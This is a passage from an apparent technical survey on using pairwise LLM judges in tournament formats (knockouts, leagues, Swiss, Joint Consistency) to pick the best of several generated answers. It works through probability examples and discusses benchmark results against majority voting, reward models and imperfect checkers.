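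- A: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.58
- B: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.72
- C: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.40

B therefore almost always wins a large league, while A almost always wins a large knockout. B leads the league because it beats C, the most common opponent, far more reliably than A does.

In Example C.4, A beats C 90% of the time but beats B only 40% of the time, and B and C are evenly matched. The judge is below chance on one mixed pair, so the knockout's assumption fails. The win rates are

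- A: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.72
- B: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.52
- C: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.42

This time a large league almost always finds A, while a very large knockout, as shown earlier, almost never does.

The winner of a league depends on the generator as well as the judge. In Example C.4, A's lead over B is half of C's share minus 0.1, whatever A's share is, so A comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. In Example C.3, A's lead is 0.1 minus 0.4 times C's share, so A would win if C made up less than a quarter. Improving the generator so that it stops making an easily spotted mistake could therefore make a working league fail, even if the judge's verdict on every pair stays the same.

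Without labels, a user can't tell which of the two cases applies. But if a knockout and a league repeatedly choose different answers from the same candidates, the candidates' strength depends heavily on which opponents they face, and the problem deserves a closer look.

### The cost of finding the best candidate

*Computing with Noisy Information*, a 1994 paper by Uriel Feige and colleagues that Guan and Du cite, studies how many noisy comparisons it takes to find the largest of N items. If every comparison is wrong with the same probability below one half, independently of the others, the number needed to keep the chance of failure below δ is proportional to N ln(1/δ). Ranking all N items takes more comparisons, in proportion to N ln(N/δ).

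A knockout can reach this rate if the number of verdicts per match rises from round to round. Later rounds have fewer matches, so extra verdicts there add less to the total. With one correct candidate out of eight and q = 0.8, a three-round bracket with one, three and then five verdicts per match uses 15 verdicts and finds the correct answer 67.5% of the time. Reversing the order to five, three and one gives the same success rate but uses 27 verdicts. The order matters even more if the persuasive opponents come in the later rounds.

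Finding the single best candidate is harder than finding one of many correct ones. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) models N ranked sports teams in which the stronger team wins each match with the same probability, however large the gap in strength. Its equation for a knockout is the one-round rule in another form. If the teams above any chosen rank count as correct, their share of the remaining teams grows as the rule predicts.

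If the stronger team wins each match with probability w, a knockout champion's typical rank divided by the number of teams, N, is N^(−β), where β = log₂(2w). With 1,024 teams, the champion typically ranks around ninth if w = 0.8 and around 165th if w = 0.6. Bigger knockouts produce stronger champions, but Ben-Naim and colleagues call them "efficient but unfair" because even the weakest team's chance of winning falls only as a power of N.

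A single league is much less likely to pick a weak winner, but it still leaves about √N teams in contention, or roughly 32 out of 1,024. Over a full league, the expected numbers of wins for two neighbours in the ranking differ by only 2w − 1, which is less than one win, while luck shifts each total by an amount proportional to √N. Separating the best team from the second-best therefore takes about N repetitions of the league. Each repetition has about N²/2 matches, so the total number of matches grows as N³.

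Ben-Naim and colleagues propose gradual elimination as a remedy. Every team plays some preliminary matches, and the best few qualify and play each other many times. For N teams, the total number of matches then grows as N^(9/5). The exponent comes from balancing the number of matches in the two stages. If each team plays about N^(4/5) preliminary matches, luck can displace the best team by up to about N^(3/5) places, so about N^(3/5) teams must qualify. The preliminary stage then takes about N × N^(4/5) matches and the repeated league among the qualifiers about (N^(3/5))³, both of which equal N^(9/5). For 32 teams, this suggests 16 preliminary matches each and eight qualifiers.

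These scaling laws omit constant factors and are little help in choosing among eight candidates. Gradual elimination also makes more sense for essays or designs, where the user wants the best of a large pool, than for a maths problem, where any correct solution is enough.

### Experiments comparing the formats

Chen and colleagues ran a full league on GPQA with four verdicts for each pair. With a mixture of two models, accuracy rose from 45% to 53% as the number of candidates grew to 16. The league beat a knockout on the same candidates in some settings and lost to it in others, mostly by small margins. With 16 candidates, the league takes 480 verdicts and the knockout takes 60, so on this evidence the league's extra verdicts are not worth collecting. A league with fewer opponents per candidate needs far fewer verdicts, and accuracy stopped improving at about four or five opponents, close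 to its level in the full league with all 15.

New runs of the league raised the mixture's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions that had both right and wrong candidates and a positive estimated gap Δ. As with the knockout, the modest overall gain combines a large gain on questions where the condition seems to hold with little or no gain on the rest.

Guan and Du compared several formats on their 300 legal-move chess problems, again with eight candidates and a vote among five criteria.

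| Format | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One random candidate | 57.3% | 96.0% |
| Knockout | 70.0% | 98.7% |
| Swiss | 70.3% | 98.0% |
| Double elimination | 72.3% | 99.0% |
| Full league | 75.7% | not tested |

GPT-5.2 produced at least one legal candidate out of eight on 80% of problems, so no format could exceed 80%. The Gemini results are too close to 100% to distinguish between the formats.

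Chance could easily explain the differences between the knockout, Swiss and double-elimination formats for GPT-5.2. When Guan and Du redrew the knockout bracket five times, its accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 71.3%. The Swiss result falls within that range, as expected if the format is effectively a knockout with surplus matches. Double elimination got only three more problems right than the best of the redrawn knockouts. On another task, choosing the strongest move, double elimination ranked first of the three formats for Gemini but last for GPT-5.2.

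The full league's lead is harder to dismiss, since the league solved 17 more problems than the knockout. Guan and Du's conclusion that the knockout captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons is generous. A perfect choice would add 22.7 points to a random pick, and the knockout gained 12.7 of them (56%), while the league gained 18.3 (81%). But the league used four times as many matches, and a knockout with more criteria or more verdicts per match might have closed some of the gap using the same compute as the league.

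The bracket test gave similarly narrow ranges on other tasks, such as 80.7–84.0% for GPT-5.2 on the AIME. Guan and Du explain that most problems have several correct candidates, so if one gets an unlucky draw, another can win. But the winner may change on individual problems without much effect on the average, because a gain on one problem can cancel a loss on another. The test is good evidence that bracket luck won't distort a benchmark score, but weaker evidence that a user can trust one bracket on one problem.

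### Fitting scores to a sample of matches

Zhou and colleagues use a sampled league inside a larger system that also rewrites the candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 programs for a competition problem and then judges them. Each program meets four random opponents, which takes 40 comparisons, and the system fits Bradley-Terry scores with a small penalty on large values. It discards the bottom quarter, keeps the top quarter, and has the model rewrite the top three quarters using the judge's criticisms. After three such cycles, each program meets ten opponents, and the one with the highest score wins. The total is

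20 + 3 × (40 + 15) + 100 = 285 calls,

in only eight sequential rounds.

Before any rewriting, selection alone raised the pass rate over 192 problems from 61% for a random program to 72% for the top-scored one. At least one of the 20 programs was correct on 83% of problems, so forty comparisons achieved half of the possible gain. On the hardest third of problems, selection raised the pass rate from 11% to 23%, where the maximum possible was 50%. The judge was good at this task, picking the correct program in 86% of 500 pairs that each had one correct and one incorrect program.

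Four opponents may be too few once the remaining candidates are of similar quality. On the hard problems, the top-scored program passed 42% of the time after both the first and second rewrites, then 50% after the final round with ten opponents. Zhou and colleagues credit the additional comparisons for this gain. However, the programs had also been rewritten a third time, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

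They also simulated how to divide a fixed budget between writing and judging, using stored verdicts on 40 candidates for each of ten hard problems. With 120 calls, the best split was 20 candidates with ten opponents each. The best number of candidates grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.6, so a user who doubles the budget should write about 50% more candidates and give each about 30% more opponents. Ten problems is a small basis for a general rule, but the result suggests splitting any extra budget between writing and judging.

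With a less reliable judge, the accuracy of the same system's top-scored answer fell from 58.5% to 54.3% over two cycles on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Accuracy rose in mathematics, biology and physics and fell in the humanities and social sciences, but each of these fields except mathematics had only six to eight questions.

### Knockouts for ranking models

A single knockout gives almost no information about the order of the losers, but many knockouts together can rank models. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) runs a new random bracket among the models for every prompt, then fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the matches. With 19 models and 500 prompts, this takes 9,000 matches, compared with 9,500 for judging every model against a fixed baseline response. Every model plays at least once per prompt, and the strong ones play more often. A direct match can also separate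 two responses that would both beat the baseline or both lose to it, which the baseline method can't do.

In simulations based on Chatbot Arena ratings, Son and colleagues varied the number of models, the number of prompts and the judge's accuracy, which ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. In every setting, their method gave a ranking closer to the true one than the baseline method did. However, the published formula for the simulated judge multiplies a model's true win probability by the judge's accuracy, so at an accuracy of 0.6 each of two equal models wins 30% of the time, and the formula doesn't account for the other 40%. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how well the method works with an inaccurate judge.

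The tests with real judges are more informative. This table gives the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena for 19 models and 500 prompts.

| Judge | Fixed baseline | Knockouts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.756 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.592 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.089 | −0.124 |

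Knockouts helped the middling judges most, made little difference to the best ones, and made the two worst judges worse. A likely reason the worst judges did worse is that a knockout gives more matches to the models a judge prefers, so a judge with bad preferences uses more of its verdicts on the wrong models. All these judges are now old, so the pattern is probably a better guide than the exact figures.

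### Which format to use

A knockout is the sensible default when the problem has a right answer and the judge is reliable on most pairs. If the judge often gives different verdicts on the same pair, any extra money is best spent on more verdicts per match, with most of them in the late rounds. If the judge nearly always repeats its verdict, double elimination is the cheapest way to give a correct candidate another chance, and a full league is affordable for up to about eight candidates.

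A sampled league with four or five opponents per candidate suits a user who needs an answer quickly or has a judge with a few known blind spots. It works best when the most common wrong answers are easy to reject. If one wrong answer beats the others especially convincingly, as in Example C.3, a knockout is safer. To find the best of many essays, a user can run a sampled league to reduce the pool to a handful, then a full league with several verdicts per pair to choose among them.

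A user with labelled problems can compare the formats by collecting every pairwise verdict once and replaying each format on the stored results. Eight candidates need 28 comparisons per problem, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. If correct candidates lose most of their matches against incorrect ones on some kind of problem, changing the format is unlikely to help, and the user needs a better judge.

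## Testing a tournament against simpler methods

A tournament that improves on a random pick may still not be worth running, because majority voting needs no judge and scoring each candidate once usually takes less compute. Which method chooses best depends on how a judge's errors are spread over real problems, so it can't be determined from theory.

### What a fair test needs

Every method should choose from the same candidates. Otherwise a method can win because the generator happened to write better answers for it. Sharing candidates also makes the test more precise. Suppose that out of 300 problems, only the tournament is right on 30 and only majority voting is right on 18. The tournament leads by 12 problems, or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of √48/300, or 2.3 points. That lead could easily be luck even with shared candidates. With separate candidates and accuracies near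 50%, the standard error would be about 4 points.

The lowest baseline is picking a candidate at random, and its accuracy is best measured as the average over the whole pool. A tournament must beat majority voting to justify using a judge. The ceiling on its accuracy is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. This ceiling can be uninformative on multiple-choice questions, because eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time.

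The labels must also be more reliable than the method under test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, selected programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then labelled them with a much longer set of tests, which many of them failed. If they had used the ordinary tests for the labels too, every selected program would have counted as correct.

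Comparing methods on the same candidates ignores the calls used for judging, so a second comparison should give each method the same budget. A knockout with eight candidates and four verdicts per match takes 36 calls, including the eight that generate the candidates. Majority voting could use those calls to collect 36 answers. If the judge is a smaller model than the generator, money is a better measure of the budget than calls.

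Finally, the evaluator should separate failures where no candidate was correct from failures where the method passed over a correct one. In the running example with q = 0.8, the tournament selects a correct candidate 56.7% of the time. All eight candidates are wrong in 16.8% of tournaments, and every correct candidate is eliminated in the remaining 26.5%. A better judge can reduce only the second kind of failure, while reducing the first requires more candidates or a better generator.

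### The first direct test of the theory

Chen and colleagues tested their theorems on models that are now well out of date. On GPQA, the accuracy of the mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. On GPQA-diamond, a 198-question subset, the accuracy of QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, rose from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates.

With the same number of candidates, the knockout consistently beat majority voting for every model except Llama 3.1. It kept its advantage when the comparison counted model calls instead of candidates. For the mixture, a knockout of eight candidates was more accurate than a vote among 64, and it took 36 calls instead of 64. For QwQ-32B, a knockout of four with two verdicts per match took 10 calls and beat a vote among 16. The accuracy of voting had also nearly stopped rising by then, so more votes would probably not have matched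 the knockout.

The knockout could have used even fewer judge calls, since more than two verdicts per match made little difference for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 used alone. Chen and colleagues ran the judge at a temperature of 0.1, so repeated verdicts were mostly the same, and two were enough to show each pair in both orders. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict helped more than adding verdicts, especially in large tournaments.

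The accuracy curves level off well below 100%, which is consistent with the theorems, since these guarantee success only on problems that satisfy Assumption 2.1. As N grows, accuracy on a whole benchmark is therefore guaranteed to reach only the share of problems that satisfy it. Even on questions where the judge's estimated accuracy was above one half, accuracy levelled off after rising from 55% to 80%, because some questions passed that filter by luck.

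Chen and colleagues report no error bars because repeating the experiments would have cost too much. They ran one large tournament per question for each model and dataset. The figures for small N are averages over many small brackets within that tournament, but the last value on each curve comes from a single winner per question. The standard error of that last value is about three points for QwQ-32B and roughly half that for the mixture on the full set. The rises of 10 and 12 points are much too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences between curves could be.

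They also left out best-of-N with a reward model, arguing that an external scorer would make a fair comparison difficult. Their experiments therefore can't show whether a tournament makes better use of a judge than scoring does.

### A knockout with several criteria

Guan and Du compared their knockout with majority voting and two scoring methods. Three models each wrote eight candidates per problem, and GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them. The problems were 150 from the AIME, 93 from HMMT, 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and two sets of 300 chess problems. In one set of chess problems, the model had to give any legal destination for a piece, and in the other it had to choose the strongest move.

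One scoring method used a small reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The other had the same judge models approve or reject each candidate on the same five criteria, then chose the candidate with the most approvals. The second method is the fairest comparison because it differs from the knockout mainly in judging candidates one at a time.

The table gives accuracy on the four sets with right answers. It includes the version of the knockout in which five generic verdicts decide each match.

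| Generator and problems | Majority voting | Reward model | Approvals | Knockout, generic | Knockout, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 48.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, legal moves | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
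| GPT-5.2, AIME | 66.0% | 68.0% | 78.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 26.9% | 30.1% | 36.6% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.2, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.0% | 11.7% | 12.7% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2, legal moves | 52.7% | 58.3% | 62.0% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 21.3% | 24.0% | 28.7% | not tested | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT | 7.5% | 6.5% | 7.5% | not tested | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.3% | 12.0% | 11.3% | not tested | 14.3% |
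| Qwen3-8B, legal moves | 10.7% | 11.0% | 10.3% | not tested | 15.7% |

The knockout with five criteria came first in 14 of 15 settings, counting the strongest-move problems. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro on legal moves, where majority voting solved one more problem out of 300 than the knockout.

Some of these leads could be due to chance. Guan and Du calculated 95% intervals for the ten settings with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Two of the ten intervals for the difference from majority voting include zero, both for Gemini 3.1 Pro on nearly saturated problems. Three of the ten intervals for the difference from approvals include or touch zero, and both HMMT results are among them. Guan and Du give no intervals for Qwen3-8B or for the comparison with the reward model.

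Majority voting is an unusually weak baseline on the legal-move problems. With GPT-5.2 it scored 52.7%, lower than the 57.3% from picking a candidate at random. A piece often has several legal squares, so the correct candidates can be spread across different squares while the wrong ones all give the same square.

Forced mates can also skew the strongest-move results. After each chosen move, a chess engine rated the position in pawns and counted a forced mate as 100, so one extra mate raises the average over 300 positions by a third of a pawn. The knockout's lead over approvals was about 0.1 pawns for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the narrow intervals make a stray mate an unlikely cause. For Qwen3-8B the lead was 0.54 pawns with no interval, and one or two mates could account for all of it.

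Guan and Du also had GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge their own solutions. The knockout beat majority voting and approvals in all ten settings, by as little as one problem and as much as 10 percentage points. So these judges don't simply repeat the mistakes they made as generators, although this test also lacks uncertainty intervals.

### The generic judge against voting

When Guan and Du ran the same knockout without the criteria, using one generic verdict per match, it did worse than majority voting in six of the ten settings they tested. Using five verdicts per match raised the scores slightly, but the knockout still did worse than majority voting in the same six settings. On Humanity's Last Exam with Gemini 3.1 Pro, majority voting scored 48.0%, while the generic knockout scored 42.7% with one verdict and 43.3% with five. On the strongest-move problems with GPT-5.2, the one-verdict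 knockout averaged 1.31 pawns, slightly below the 1.38 of a random candidate.

With five verdicts per match, the generic knockout also scored below approvals in nine of the ten settings. This weakens the general case for comparison, since using one general prompt to ask which solution is better won't necessarily beat checking each solution against several criteria. Combining comparison with criteria still worked best.

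The combination also takes a lot of computation. Seven matches with five criteria and both orders take 70 judge calls, compared with 40 for approvals and none for voting. Guan and Du gave each method the same number of candidates, not the same amount of computation. They varied that number from 1 to 16, and the knockout stayed level or ahead in eight of ten combinations of generator and dataset. But a user could put the computation for 70 judge calls into generating more candidates, though probably fewer than 70 because the judges were smaller models than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues' flat voting curves suggest that extra votes would not have closed the larger gaps.

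### Where the failures come from

Guan and Du break down the failures of 16-candidate tournaments. The last column below, calculated from their figures, covers only problems with at least one correct candidate.

| Problems and generator | Correct winner | No correct candidate | Correct one passed over | Success where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
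| AIME, GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 13.3% | 1.3% | 98.5% |
| HMMT, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1% | 34.4% | 6.5% | 90.2% |
| HMMT, GPT-5.2 | 41.9% | 57.0% | 1.1% | 97.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.0% | 34.3% | 13.7% | 79.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 72.0% | 12.7% | 54.8% |
| Legal moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Legal moves, GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 19.0% | 8.7% | 89.3% |

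On HMMT with GPT-5.2, a perfect judge would have raised the number of problems solved by only one, out of 93. The generator produced no correct answer to 53 of them, so a better judge would not be worth the money there.

Guan and Du conclude that most errors come from the generator. This is true of the totals but understates how often the judge fails on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.2's 16 attempts included a correct answer on only 84 of the 300 questions, and the knockout missed it on 38 of those 84. The questions are multiple-choice, and 16 random guesses among ten options would include the right one 81% of the time. GPT-5.2 evidently kept giving the same wrong answers, and a judge from the same family may find those answers convincing too.

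Guan and Du read through the cases where the knockout passed over a correct candidate and found two recurring causes. Either the criteria conflicted and a narrow majority favoured the wrong solution, or a correct candidate met a strong opponent early. However, the earlier bracket test suggests that the draw has only a small effect on average.

### Tournaments that lose to simpler methods

Developers can also train a judge specifically for comparisons, and Guan and Du describe two such systems from 2025. PairJudge RM, a reward model trained on a large set of compared solutions, selects maths answers through a knockout. Reward Reasoning Models use reinforcement learning to train judges to reason before deciding, and combine the verdicts through a knockout or a league with Elo ratings. The JETTS benchmark, also from 2025, tests how well judges select responses, using a league in which the judge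 sees each pair in both orders.

In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) ran PairJudge RM's knockout format with an ordinary model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the judge. They used 30 questions from each of four maths competitions, with candidate solutions from up to 58 models. They compared the knockout with majority voting and with several methods in which the judge marks each solution from 0 to 1. One picks the solution with the highest mark. Another adds up the marks of all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

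Their own method, Joint Consistency, combines these totals with comparisons. In its simpler version, the score of answer k is

score(k) = μ · (sum of the marks of solutions with answer k) + Σ_m (average probability that a solution with answer k beats one with answer m).

The first term is a vote weighted by the judge's marks, and the second scores each distinct answer on its comparisons with the others. The weight μ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The first term grows with the number of solutions, but the second depends only on the number of distinct answers, so in a large pool the comparisons matter mostly when the vote is close. The full version also subtracts a penalty when solutions with the same answer get different results against the same opponent.

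The next table shows their average results over 12 settings with candidates from all the models, and over six settings with candidates from only the weakest models.

| Method | All generators | Weakest generators |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 75.4% | 30.2% |
| Majority voting | 94.8% | 50.3% |
| Highest single mark | 88.8% | 52.1% |
| Highest total of marks | 96.5% | 56.9% |
| Knockout | 95.1% | 45.8% |
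| League of answers, Bradley-Terry scores | 86.2% | 55.2% |
| Joint Consistency | 97.1% | 61.9% |

With all the generators, the knockout lost to majority voting in four of the 12 settings and to the total of marks in 11. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. But the knockout would have to do clearly better than the total of marks to be worth using, because the total needs only one judge call per candidate and has no rounds to wait for.

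The knockout did far worse with the weakest generators. On AIME problems with candidates from the three weakest models, it chose a correct answer 9.3% of the time, compared with 11.2% for a random candidate and 19.6% for majority voting. With the five weakest, the figures were 13.6%, 16.0% and 29.5%.

The judge's errors can't easily explain a result this bad. By the one-round rule, a knockout does worse than a random pick only if the judge is wrong in most mixed matches on at least some problems. But leagues using the same judge model reached 27.0% and 36.3% on these problems, which would be very unlikely if the judge were usually wrong. Some difference in how the knockout was run probably contributed, so these two results are weak evidence against knockouts in general.

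On the November HMMT problems, the Bradley-Terry league chose a correct answer only 68.0% of the time, while a random candidate from the larger pools was correct 87.7% of the time. The league counted each distinct answer as one competitor however many solutions supported it, so an answer that most of the models agreed on had the same starting position as one model's mistake. A random pick benefits from agreement because it is more likely to select a popular answer. Any tournament among distinct answers ignores this agreement unless it also counts votes, as Joint Consistency does.

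Joint Consistency beat the total of marks by 2.5 to 4 points on the hardest sixth of the questions, but the two methods were within a point of each other on the rest. The hardest sixth has only 20 questions. The value of μ is also in the range that worked best on eight of these same questions, which may slightly favour Joint Consistency.

Yao and colleagues used those eight questions to measure how spending on comparisons affects accuracy. They ranked answers by comparisons alone and varied how many of the most common answers they included. With most of the available solutions in the pool, accuracy was 60.6% with two answers, 85.6% with four and 86.2% with eight, then fell to 63.1% with twenty. The judging cost rose from $0.34 to $38.75. Using the total of marks instead gave about 63% accuracy for $0.83. Yao and colleagues chose these questions for their low accuracy and wide variety of answers,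 so the gains would be smaller on ordinary problems. The fall in accuracy after eight answers is still a good reason to exclude rare answers before paying for comparisons.

### The limits of an imperfect checker

Another simple method is to generate solutions until one passes a check, such as a set of unit tests. Suppose each solution is correct with probability p and the checker accepts every correct solution, but also accepts a share f of the incorrect ones. The first solution it accepts is then correct with probability

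p / (p + (1 − p)f),

however many attempts this takes. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the result is 71.4%. Generating more solutions makes it more likely that one will pass, but a solution that passes is no more likely to be correct.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For HumanEval+, they collected at least 200 programs per task from each model. Weaker models produced more false positives, meaning incorrect programs that passed the ordinary tests. For several weaker models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could make these models match it. All the models tested are now old, but the argument applies to any pair of models with this gap.

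They then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program, a penalty to each false positive, and zero if no program passed. Even with no penalty for generating more programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be a false positive. When the penalty for a false positive exceeds the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero.

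In theory, a knockout doesn't have the same cap, because every round raises the odds of a correct winner as long as the judge picks a correct response over an incorrect one more than half the time. In the running example, a knockout using the judge with q = 0.8 needs 16 candidates to match the checker's 71.4%, while the checker needs fewer than four attempts on average. With 32 candidates, the knockout reaches 84%. Stroebl and colleagues treat ranking candidates as a separate method from accepting or rejecting them, so their measurements don't apply directly to tournaments.

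Their penalty for wrong answers does apply here, because a knockout always names a winner, whereas a checker can reject every candidate. With eight candidates and q = 0.8, the winner is correct 56.7% of the time, so giving no answer is better when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the reward for a right one.

A user can also combine the two methods by holding a knockout among solutions that have passed a check. If 71.4% of those solutions are correct, a knockout of eight with q = 0.6 raises this to about 82%, while one with q = 0.4 lowers it to about 58%. The incorrect solutions that pass are the ones that look most like correct ones, so the judge may well be less accurate on them than on ordinary candidates. The evaluator should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on pairs in which both solutions have passed the check.
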